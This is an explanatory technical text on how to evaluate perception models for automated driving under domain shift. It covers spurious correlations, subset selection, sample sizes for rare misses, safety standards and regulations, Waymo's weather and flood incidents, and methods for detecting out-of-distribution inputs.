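Many researchers took accuracy on the line as a sign that spurious features, such as the grass behind a cow, rarely cause harm in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern reflects the choice of test data. A cow classifier that relies on grass will score higher on ordinary photographs. If the target photographs show cows on beaches, relying on grass lowers its score there, so models that do so more score better in the source domain and worse in the target. If the target photographs also show cows on grass, relying on it helps in both domains, and source and target accuracy rise together.

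On many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen and colleagues argue that such benchmarks cannot test whether a model relies on spurious features, because relying on them does not lower its out-of-distribution accuracy. They derive conditions under which a shift does expose this reliance, and prove that the pattern then disappears. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show it. This offers another reason why empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is so hard to beat on the usual benchmarks, where a method that discards spurious features does not score higher for doing so.

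Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses chest X-rays to show how a high test score can mislead. In one dataset, many images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube can score well on similar data but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

A benchmark with a rising line can still give valid scores for the conditions a model will meet, if it samples those conditions fairly. The line also reveals harmful features only if the models differ in how much they use them. If they all rely on grass equally, their scores can rise together even on a test set full of beaches.

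A rising line over a whole test set can also hide a falling one within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such subsets with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the source data, and record which target images each one classifies correctly.
2. Give every target image a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent until source accuracy and accuracy on the selected images are as negatively correlated as possible.
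3. Check the correlation with models that played no part in the selection.

Across all 6,122 images from one of Beery's camera-trap locations, models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with their accuracy at the training locations. On a selected 1,000 of those images, the correlation was −0.77, so the models that did best at the training locations tended to do worst. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared night pictures, while the rejected ones included bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

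Searching for a negative correlation makes it easier to find one, so the method needs controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so OODSelect was not just picking hard images. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower covered 75% of a chest X-ray test set but only 6% of the sketches in PACS. The correlations do not prove that a spurious feature is the cause, and label noise could contribute. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also produce a negative correlation.

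A driving model with a better average over all night images than another model may still do worse on small, recognisable groups of images, such as those of pedestrians in dark clothing on unlit roads. Results for these groups are therefore worth reporting separately.

### Choosing a model on the target data

Selecting a model with target images raises its reported score partly through luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 networks on 100 night images, and each network has a true accuracy of 50% at night. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, even though all are equally accurate. Testing the selected network on new images removes this upward bias.

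The second is information that would not exist in practice. When DomainBed used target images to choose the network, ERM gained 5.5 points on camera-trap images. Luck cannot explain this gain, because DomainBed scored the networks on a separate set of target images. Choosing with target images did find better networks. But a developer preparing for an unknown country has no such images, and one who has them could also train on them.

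How networks are chosen also changes which method appears best. In DomainBed, CORAL had the highest average when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose networks with source images. MMD, which also matches feature distributions, came first when they used a held-out training domain or the target. The leads were all below one point, so none of these rankings is strong evidence for a method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings, and that papers should clearly label any result that used the target to choose them.

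The problem is worse for test-time adaptation, where a poor setting can make a model collapse. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) compared seven methods, choosing the learning rate and other settings in several ways. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs with simulated corruptions. Without adaptation, the network scored 53.6%.

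| Method | All test labels | 100 labelled test images | Source accuracy | Lowest entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TENT | 60.2 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 5.3 |
| EATA | 62.4 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 21.0 |
| AdaContrast | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 63.7 |
| MEMO | 61.3 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 61.0 |

Choosing the setting with the lowest entropy worked very badly for TENT and EATA. Both methods already minimise entropy, so a collapsed network can have the lowest entropy. The choice hardly affected MEMO, because it returns to the original parameters after every image.

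When Cygert and colleagues used all the test labels to choose settings, EATA ranked second across five datasets and TENT ranked sixth. TENT did better than EATA with four of the five ways of choosing settings without test labels. Only strategies that used some labelled data, either from the source or from 100 test images, worked consistently. Labelling 100 target images takes little work compared with labelling a training set, but the developer then needs other images for the final test.

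### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer with unlabelled images from a new country may want to estimate a model's accuracy there before paying for labels. Two neural networks agree on an image when they give it the same label, so their rate of agreement can be measured without true labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that agreement between pairs of networks often follows a line, and that when accuracy does too, the two lines have nearly the same slope and offset.

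The estimate then takes three steps:

1. Train several networks on the source data and measure how often each pair agrees on source images and on unlabelled target images.
2. Convert the agreement rates with the probit function and fit a line to them.
3. Put a network's source accuracy into this line to estimate its target accuracy.

If the fitted line has a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5, a network with 90% source accuracy should have a target accuracy of about 78%.

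The method fails when networks make the same mistakes. If every network labels the ground beside an Indian road as road, they agree completely but are all wrong. Shared training data and backbones make such errors more likely, and these errors make the estimate too high. Under concept shift, no method that uses only images can always work, because two regions with the same photographs but different labels would get the same estimate.

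Baek and colleagues report better predictions than earlier methods, even on some shifts where accuracy on the source and target domains was not linearly related. On those shifts, however, the matching slopes no longer justify the estimate. The method requires images from the target domain, and it estimates average accuracy, not how often a network misses pedestrians. It can help decide where to collect labels first, but it cannot replace testing on labelled images.

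### How many encounters a test needs

Rare errors are hard to measure because a test may contain none of them. Suppose a model detects the pedestrian in all of 300 independent encounters in fog. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of no misses would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the test only rules out miss rates above about 1%. In general, n encounters without a miss give an upper limit of about 3/n. Ruling out miss rates above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and ruling out rates above 0.01% takes about 30,000.

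One miss in 300 raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%. Comparing two models takes more data. A developer needs about 2,300 independent encounters for each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 2% from one of 1%. Testing both models on the same encounters can reduce this number.

Video frames make a test look larger than it is. If a network detects a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably do so in the next, because the person, clothing and fog are almost the same. For encounters with m frames each and a correlation r between the results of frames within an encounter, the effective sample size is

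number of frames / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If a test set has 30 encounters of 100 frames each, and frames within an encounter have a correlation of 0.9, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to 3,000/(1 + 99 × 0.9), or about 33 independent ones. If the model misses nobody, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 9%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent frames. Recording 1,000 frames per encounter would still give an effective sample of about 33.

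Encounters can also depend on one another. Thirty pedestrians filmed on one foggy morning in one town share the same fog, camera and street lamps, so they provide little evidence of how a model performs in fog elsewhere. ACDC's validation set has about 100 images per condition, which is enough to roughly compare average segmentation quality but far too few to establish a low miss rate for pedestrians.

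These limits also assume that the test images did not influence the model. If the model misses a pedestrian and a developer retrains it until it detects that pedestrian, 300 successes on the repeated test no longer justify the 1% limit.

### Why pixel scores are a poor measure of safety

mIoU counts pixels, and the number of pixels an object fills falls with the square of its distance. With a typical driving camera, a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide might fill 340 × 100 pixels at 10 m, but only 68 × 20 at 50 m, which is 25 times fewer.

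Detecting a person 50 m away can matter more than detecting one 10 m away. A car at 50 km/h needs about 28 m to stop on a dry road, assuming a one-second reaction time and a deceleration of 7 m/s². On snow, with a deceleration of 3 m/s², it needs 46 m. It can still stop for a person detected at 50 m, but braking alone cannot prevent a collision with someone first detected at 10 m.

Suppose a test contains a near person covering 34,000 pixels and a distant person covering 1,360. Model A labels the near person perfectly but misses the distant one, so its IoU for "person" is 34,000/35,360, or 96%. Model B finds both but misses a tenth of each person's pixels around the edges, so its IoU is 90%. Model A scores higher even though it misses the distant person, whom a vehicle could still have avoided.

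Averaging over classes further reduces the effect of serious errors on the score. If a model with an IoU of 70 for "person" stops detecting people completely, its mIoU over 19 classes falls by only 3.7 points. A 70-point loss on "sky" would lower it by the same amount. mIoU also doesn't measure how errors are spread over time. Missing a pedestrian in one frame in 30 is usually harmless, but missing one for two consecutive seconds may not be, even if the total number of wrong pixels is the same.

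### Scoring uncertainty and consequences

ACDC has a score that rewards a model for recognising what it cannot see. Sakaridis and colleagues use their two stages of labelling to mark as invalid the pixels that annotators could not identify reliably from the adverse image alone. The model gives each pixel a class and a confidence, and the scoring program treats pixels below a confidence threshold as rejected. For each class,

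uncertainty-aware IoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI).

TI is the number of invalid pixels the model rejects, and FI is the number of valid pixels it rejects. The final score is an average over classes and thresholds.

For example, a pedestrian might cover 100 pixels, 40 of which are invalid because they are lost in the dark. A model that labels the 60 visible pixels correctly and rejects the other 40 scores 100%. If it guesses the invalid pixels and gets 10 right, it scores 70%. If it rejects them but also rejects 20 visible pixels, it scores 80%. Both guessing and excessive caution therefore lower the score. Higher accuracy does not necessarily come with more useful confidence values. In tests on video, sound and machine vibrations, Dong and colleagues found that some specialised methods raised accuracy but made the models less trustworthy, as measured partly by how well confidence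 revealed mistakes.

The uncertainty-aware score still counts pixels and gives no extra credit for a warning that comes early enough to brake. A safety-weighted metric can weight each missed object by its distance, its speed and whether it is in the car's path. These weights are hard to choose, because a pedestrian 40 m away might need a low weight on a dry road and a high one on snow, and a person on the pavement may be about to step into the road.

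In 2020, Jonah Philion and colleagues weighted detection errors by their effect on a planner, the software that decides where the car should go, instead of choosing the weights by hand. They ran the planner once with the true positions of all objects and once with the detector's output, and measured how much its predicted path changed. Missing a parked car behind the vehicle barely changes the path, so it affects the score much less than falsely detecting a pedestrian ahead. The score depends on the planner, so if the planner responds too weakly to pedestrians, missing one will have little effect on the score.

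Unlike a segmentation score, a track test measures whether a car stops in time. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported night-time tests of automatic emergency braking in three 2023 cars. An adult dummy crossed the road in different clothing and under different levels of street lighting. Two of the cars hit it in more than 80% of runs, while the third hit it only once. Reflective clothing, which makes people easier for human drivers to see, seemed to make detection harder for the two weaker systems. The test covered only three cars and one kind of crossing, and it could not separate errors in perception from late decisions to brake.

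## Operating ranges and the evidence for safety within them

Braking tests on a track, such as those of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), measure a car in a few conditions that the testers chose. The developer of a driverless car has to state every condition in which the car may drive itself and give reasons to believe it will drive safely in them.

### The operational design domain

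Standard J3016, from the engineers' association SAE International, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the set of conditions for which developers have specifically designed a driving system, including any limits on weather, place, time of day and type of road. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives developers a common list of attributes for describing an ODD, under three headings: scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain, fog and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car's own speed). One ODD might be city streets within a mapped area, at up to 70 km/h, by day or night, with visibility of at least 200 m and no snow on the road.

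An ODD is a limit on use that a developer declares, whereas a domain in machine learning is a distribution of images and labels that exists whether or not anybody has described it. Suppose fog thickens along a road, cutting visibility from 300 m at one end to 100 m at the other. By the fog formula, a car 50 m ahead keeps 61% of its contrast at the clearer end and 22% at the foggier end. The example ODD excludes visibility below 200 m, but contrast changes little around that limit, from 49% at 210 m visibility to 45% at 190 m. The model may become unreliable well before the limit or keep working well beyond it, so only tests at several fog densities can show whether 200 m is a sensible choice.

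Moving to a new city with familiar weather can change the domain without changing the ODD. If the developer has defined the ODD by road type and weather, the new streets are inside it, although their signs, vehicles and buildings may be unlike any in the training data. If the ODD is an area on a map, a street just past the boundary is outside it, even if it looks the same as the streets inside. Robotaxi companies usually draw such a map. Before the public launch in Denver, Chuang (2026) reported in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* that Waymo had set its own boundaries, which covered most but not all of the city.

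### Low sun behind a pedestrian

Car safety standards traditionally dealt with faults, such as a broken chip or a loose wire. A camera facing a low sun has no fault, but it may still fail to show a pedestrian. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. In the standard, a triggering condition is the circumstance that sets off the failure, and a functional insufficiency is the weakness it exposes. American regulators have investigated Tesla crashes that occurred in sun glare, among other conditions.

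The sun doesn't have to be exactly behind the person. Seen from a camera 1.3 m above the road, the head of a person 1.7 m tall and 20 m away is only about 1° above the horizontal. A sun at 10° is well above the head, but its glare can still wash out that part of the image. Under ISO 21448, a developer would handle the problem roughly as follows:

1. Describe the function and its ODD, here a driverless car on city streets at up to 50 km/h, including the hours around sunrise and sunset.
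2. Identify the hazard. The car fails to brake for a pedestrian, nobody on board can correct it, and the injury could be fatal.
3. Find the causes. The low sun is the triggering condition. The insufficiencies are a sensor that saturates and a detector that has learned from few backlit people.
4. Reduce the risk. The developer could fit a camera with a wider brightness range, add lidar, collect more training images, slow the car when it faces the sun, or remove some streets from the ODD at sunset.
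5. Test the known cases on a track, in simulation and on recorded drives.
6. Search for unknown ones by driving in varied conditions. A wet road, for instance, may reflect the sun from below.
7. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking that judgement once the cars are in service.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds requirements for the parts of a car that use machine learning. The developer has to turn a goal such as "detect backlit pedestrians" into requirements for the data and the model. The data might have to include people at several distances, in light and dark clothing, with the sun at different heights and the windscreen clean and dirty. Test images should come from different drives than the training images. Annotators may also be unable to see a backlit pedestrian in the image, so they might have to label from lidar or neighbouring frames, as annotators did for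 ACDC and MUSES.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence. For example, a developer might claim that its car fails to brake for pedestrians in front of a low sun no more often than a stated rate, argue that lidar detects the person when the camera cannot, and give test results as evidence. The developer must also look for ways the argument could be wrong. Road salt might leave a film on both the windscreen and the lidar cover, in which case the two sensors would fail together. After release, the developer has to track indicators such as how often lidar detects a pedestrian the camera missed. If that happens more often than the developer assumed, the safety case needs revision, even if no car has hit anyone.

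### What the standards leave open

None of the three standards sets a maximum acceptable failure rate. ISO 21448 requires developers to set their own acceptance criteria and describes principles for choosing them, such as that a system should be at least as safe as comparable systems already in use. The failure rate developers choose greatly affects how much testing they need.

Suppose a developer accepts one collision with a backlit pedestrian per 10 million km. Its cars encounter a pedestrian in their path once every 1,000 km, and the sun is low and ahead in 2% of these encounters. That makes 10,000 encounters in 10 million km, 200 of them backlit, so the cars may fail in at most one in 200 backlit encounters, or 0.5%. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 600 independent backlit encounters without a failure. If the developer accepts only one collision per 100 million km, it takes about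 6,000.

The standards also don't specify how finely to divide the ODD, for instance whether to test sunset separately from the rest of the day. ISO 34503 defines terms for these divisions, but developers can't use it to determine which combinations of attributes are dangerous for a particular network.

### The American braking rule

Regulators can set thresholds where the standards do not. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) will require automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks in the United States. It applies to cars with human drivers, so it tests one function rather than a whole driving system. In the pedestrian tests, listed in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the car must stop or slow down on its own without touching a dummy.

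| Pedestrian | Car's speed (km/h) | Pedestrian's speed (km/h) | Light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 | 5 | Daylight and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 | 8 | Daylight |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 | 5 | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 | 0 | Daylight and dark |
| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 | 5 | Daylight and dark |

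Testers run the dark tests once with low beams and once with high beams. In the crossing test, the dummy starts 4 m from the middle of the car's path and takes about 2.9 seconds to reach it. A car at 60 km/h covers 48 m in that time. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 20 m to stop, which leaves about 1.7 seconds to detect that the dummy is crossing and start braking.

These tests are demanding but cover a narrow range of conditions. "Dark" means at most 0.2 lux from sources other than the car, about as much as a full moon gives, and "daylight" means at least 2,000 lux. Dusk and lit streets, at around 10 lux, fall between the two. The track is dry, the sensors are clean, and there is no rain, snow or fog. Testers also may not drive towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15° high and within 25° of the car's direction, which excludes the low-sun case almost exactly. Passing every test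 therefore gives no evidence about how a car would perform in the weather conditions in ACDC.

The rule is not yet binding. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in May 2024, with a deadline of September 2029 for large manufacturers. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The extension is still a proposal, although some headlines, such as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, present it as settled. The proposal would also add procedures for checking that a car detects a malfunction in the system and warns the driver.

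According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), NHTSA cited preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, in which the braking systems had trouble at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The test results support NHTSA's doubt that carmakers can comply by 2029, but they also show why a night requirement is useful. Carmakers have objected most to a different requirement, that a car avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h. Their trade association considers this unrealistic and is suing to block the rule, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

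### Consumer tests at night

Consumer programmes publish ratings, so a car that does badly can still go on sale. Euro NCAP, Europe's programme, began testing automatic braking for pedestrians at night in 2018. The test with an adult crossing the road ran at up to 60 km/h with street lamps on. Euro NCAP's protocols for 2026 divide the rating into safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and care after a crash. They also give credit for robustness, meaning that a system still works when details of a standard scenario change.

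In 2022 the IIHS introduced a night rating for pedestrian braking, in which cars are tested at about 20 and 40 km/h with an adult crossing the road, and at about 40 and 60 km/h with an adult walking along it. NHTSA planned to add pedestrian braking to its consumer ratings from model year 2026, but postponed this by one model year (NHTSA, 2025).

Crash records suggest that in older cars, the good daytime performance of automatic pedestrian braking did not carry over to the dark. In 2022 Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared cars with and without the system. Cars with it had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but she found no difference on dark roads without street lamps. The cars were from model years 2017 to 2020, before the night ratings existed, so newer ones may do better.

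### The UN rules for automated driving

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026. The rules were issued as two identical texts because they fall under two treaties with different members. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries in the 1958 treaty recognise one another's approvals, according to AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such provision.

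UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect about a month after the vote, but an official of the responsible working party told AFP he expected January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 treaty better, because its members have six months to object to a new regulation.

The rules take the same approach as UL 4600. A manufacturer must write a safety case, support it with simulation, track tests and road tests, let auditors examine how it manages safety, and report on its cars' performance after release. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This sets a general threshold, but regulators and manufacturers still have to work out what a competent driver would do in specific conditions, such as fog with 80 m of visibility.

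According to GlobalAutoRegs, the first texts do not address a taxonomy for describing ODDs, so two manufacturers could describe the same operating range in different terms. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed further amendments, including measurable criteria for the incidents that manufacturers must report. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

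The American government voted for the 1998 version but does not approve driverless cars before they go on sale. In June 2026 NHTSA also withdrew its plan for a voluntary programme to evaluate them, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). States and the companies therefore have much of the control over where such cars may drive.

### How Waymo extends its range

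Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, began in warm places such as Phoenix and is now moving into cities with snow. In Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company describes four steps:

1. Study the conditions. Waymo distinguishes many kinds of winter weather, from a light dusting to a whiteout, and has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow.
2. Design one system for all of them. The cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, with heated parts that help to keep the sensors clean. The software tells snow, slush and ice from bare road, and slows the car when it loses grip.
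3. Validate the system on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, including a simulated snowfall in New Orleans.
4. Open the service, with guidelines for when the cars may operate in local conditions.

Waymo collects snowy drives and trains on them, so the system it calls generalisable isn't an example of domain generalisation in the strict sense. Its account also includes no error rates. The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety in snow. Even 90,000 miles without a crash would only rule out, at 95% confidence, rates above about one crash per 30,000 miles, while American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. Simulation can cover far more miles, but its results depend on how realistic the simulated snow and ice are.

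Evidence from last winter also comes mainly from the company. In March 2026 Waymo released footage of its cars in six snowy places. Hunt (2026) noted that the Philadelphia street in the footage was lightly dusted and freshly ploughed, and that the cars met harder conditions in New York, Denver and Detroit. The cars in Philadelphia still had a person in the driver's seat. Selected footage shows that the cars can drive in snow, but not how often they make mistakes.

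In Denver, Waymo began driverless rides for its employees in the summer of 2026 and opened the service to the public in September. It began driverless tests in Detroit later in the year, with employees as the first passengers. But running driverless cars in a snowy city does not necessarily mean running them in snow. So far, the public evidence from this winter is about rain. In late November the company was still testing in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

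### Flooded roads

On 4 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio got stuck in high water. On 20 April, floodwater from a creek swept another away, and a crew recovered it four days later, as WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports. Cameras in Austin also filmed Waymo cars driving onto a flooded street and stalling. Waymo then recalled all 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

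At least part of the failure was in decision-making rather than perception, and a more accurate segmentation model would not fix that part. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), NHTSA found that the software could recognise the hazard and slow the car, but might still let it drive into standing water on faster roads.

While engineers worked on the software, Waymo narrowed the ODD by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps. But limits on driving in rain only indirectly limit exposure to flooding. A creek can keep rising after the rain stops, and a blocked drain can flood a single street. After the update, another Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

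In November, during heavy rain in San Francisco, Waymo cars made a different error by stopping in or near the water and blocking streets and crossings. The software may have become more cautious after the recall, although neither Waymo nor NHTSA has confirmed this. The company suspended its service for a day, and did so again on 23 November before a forecast storm arrived. Pausing service based on a forecast is a crude but dependable way to stay inside an ODD, because it doesn't depend on the cars detecting the flood.

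Regulators can narrow the operating range too. In the same month, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after three drove into a construction zone. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that officials cited repeated such incidents, while the company pointed out that the recent ones had caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. An ODD that lists only places and weather does not cover lane closures or police hand signals.

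### Whether evidence from one city counts in the next

Waymo argues that the driving system it has validated in foggy San Francisco can also handle snowy Denver, because the system is the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites company data from 170 million driverless miles that put Waymo at 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. This record is strong evidence for safety in a new city if most dangerous situations, such as a person stepping out between parked cars, are common to all cities.

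But those figures come from the company and from cities where it already operates. There is less independent data. NHTSA counted about 120 crashes a month involving automated driving systems in early 2026, up from 85 a month in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. The count covers all companies and is not adjusted for mileage, so it cannot show whether driving became safer.

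Evidence for a claim about new cities depends on the number of cities tested as well as the number of miles driven. Waymo added Denver to 11 other cities. Even if those 11 had been a random sample and the system had worked well in all of them, it could still fail in up to 24% of cities, at 95% confidence. The sample was not random, because Waymo chose where to start and left most of the snowy cities for later. The detectors that learned the size of German cars and then misjudged American ones show that a system can do well where it was trained and badly elsewhere for a reason nobody had thought to test.

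A more careful approach is to transfer the evidence one set of conditions at a time. Night drives on dry streets in Phoenix could count towards the same conditions in Denver, while snow would need new tests. This works only if conditions do not interact. Snow at night may be harder than results for snow and darkness separately would suggest, and testing every combination would take many tests, since six attributes with three levels each give 729 combinations. Waymo does not seem to rely on transfer alone, as it spent months mapping the roads, training the system and carrying employees before it opened in Denver.

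Evidence of failure in one city applies to other cities more readily than evidence of safety does. A flood in San Antonio led to a recall of Waymo's whole fleet, and a ban in California led the company to suspend freeway rides in every city. The cars share their software, so a fault found in one place probably exists in the others, whereas a safe record in one place may depend on conditions that other cities lack.

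## Detecting that conditions are beyond what the model can handle

Waymo can suspend its service when forecasters predict a storm, but forecasts don't cover a patch of fog in a dip, dust behind a lorry or mud on a lens. A car has to recognise these from its own sensor data, early enough to slow down or hand control to a driver.

### Unusual images, wrong answers and impaired sensors

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the image is unlike the training data, which is the subject of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection; whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong; and whether something has impaired the sensor. The answers can differ, but they often coincide. A night image, for example, is noisy, hard to label and unfamiliar to a model trained on daytime images.

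| Scene | Unlike the training data? | Answer likely to be wrong? | Sensor impaired? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hot-air balloon in a field beside a clear, dry road | Yes | Not for the road or the traffic | No |
| A distant two-wheeler that could be a bicycle or a motorcycle | No | Yes | No |
| Mud on a corner of the lens that shows only sky | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Fog like that in the training images, hiding a stopped car | No | Yes, where the car is | Yes |

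The foggy scene is the most dangerous of these, and even a good model does not remove the danger. Suppose fog hides a car in one of every 50 patches that look like this one. A perfectly calibrated model, whose confidence matches how often it is right, would label the patch "road" with 98% confidence, and a rule that accepts every answer above 95% would accept that label. But a 2% chance of a stopped car is far too high to keep driving at full speed, so the threshold has to depend on how much harm a mistake would cause.

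### Confidence

The cheapest warning signal is the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a score z_c for each class c, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any class. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in 2016 that confidence tends to be lower for wrong answers and unfamiliar images than for correct answers on familiar ones. It remains the standard baseline for detecting errors and unfamiliar images.

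The softmax uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 for road, pavement and car give "road" a probability of 94%, and so do scores of −6, −9 and −10, although the second set may mean that none of the classes fits. Some detectors therefore use the highest raw score instead. The probabilities also have to add up to 1, so when an auto-rickshaw appears, a model with no class for it must divide all the probability among wrong classes.

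Confidence can also rise without better evidence. If a change in the image doubles the scores to 8, 2 and 0, the probability of "road" goes from 94% to 99.7%. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for a common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes confidence towards 100%. Pixels have a maximum value, so the proof does not apply directly to photographs, but it shows that ordinary training does not guarantee low confidence on strange inputs.

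Developers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant called the temperature, which they choose on validation images. A temperature of 2 lowers the 94% in the example to 74%. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested this correction on images with simulated corruptions. It worked on ordinary test images but became less reliable as the corruptions grew more severe. A temperature chosen on clear streets may therefore be wrong in fog.

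### Disagreement and distance

An ensemble is a set of networks, often five, trained separately on the same task. Their disagreement can reveal uncertainty that a single network's confidence does not show. If one network gives "road" 90% and "person" 10%, and another gives the reverse, both are confident, but their average is 50% for each class. The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the networks, here 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both networks had given each class 50%, the disagreement would be zero, because both would have made the same uncertain prediction.

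Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles held up better under shift than the other methods they compared. But an ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation of one, which is a lot for a car's onboard computer. The networks can also make the same mistake, which is a problem for Baek and colleagues' method too. If fog completely hides a car, for example, all five networks can label that area "road".

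A different approach compares an image's features with those of the training images. If z is the feature vector of the new image, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training features, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Dividing by the covariance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. A change of 5 units in a feature with a standard deviation of 1 adds 25 to D², while the same change in an unrelated feature with a standard deviation of 10 adds only 0.25. Kimin Lee and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in 2018, with a separate mean for each class.

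The distance between an image's features and those seen in training depends on what the backbone has learned to ignore. Domain generalisation aims to give a foggy street nearly the same features as a clear one, and the closer it comes to succeeding, the less useful the distance is for detecting fog. This is harmless if the features still represent every car, but dangerous if they look normal for the buildings and the road while no longer representing a car that is there. A balloon causes the opposite error, because its features may be far from any in training even though it is safe to drive past.

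### Measuring visibility and dirt

A system can also estimate the physical condition directly. In daytime fog, the farther of two identical lane markings loses more contrast, and by the fog formula the ratio of the nearer marking's contrast to the farther one's is exp(β × the difference in distance). Suppose the paint is 66 brightness levels above the asphalt at 20 m and 36 levels above at 40 m. The ratio is 1.83, so β is ln(1.83)/20, or 0.03 per metre, and visibility is about 100 m. This works without any examples of fog, but it needs a road with markings and fairly even fog.

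A program can detect glare by counting the pixels at their maximum value. Dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the street moves past, so a patch that hardly changes for several seconds may be dirt, unless it shows a clear sky or the car's own bonnet. Developers can also train a network to recognise dirt. WoodScape, a driving dataset that the supplier Valeo published in 2019, includes images with labels for clean, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque areas of the lens.

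Direct estimates handle the hidden car better than the other signals do. A visibility estimate of 100 m is a reason to slow down even if the model has detected nothing in the fog. But developers need to anticipate each kind of impairment. An estimator for fog and dirt will not react to a clear view of an unfamiliar vehicle, so the signals complement one another.

### Coverage and selective risk

All these signals come down to a score s(x) and a threshold τ. The system accepts the model's answer if s(x) is at least τ and rejects it otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts:

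coverage = P(s(X) ≥ τ).

Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the score ranks wrong answers below right ones. The table shows an invented example in which a developer uses one threshold for all weather.

| Condition | Frames | Errors | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
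| Clear | 10,000 | 300 | 9,500 | 95 | 95% | 1.0% |
| Fog | 500 | 75 | 400 | 40 | 80% | 10.0% |
| Both | 10,500 | 375 | 9,900 | 135 | 94% | 1.4% |

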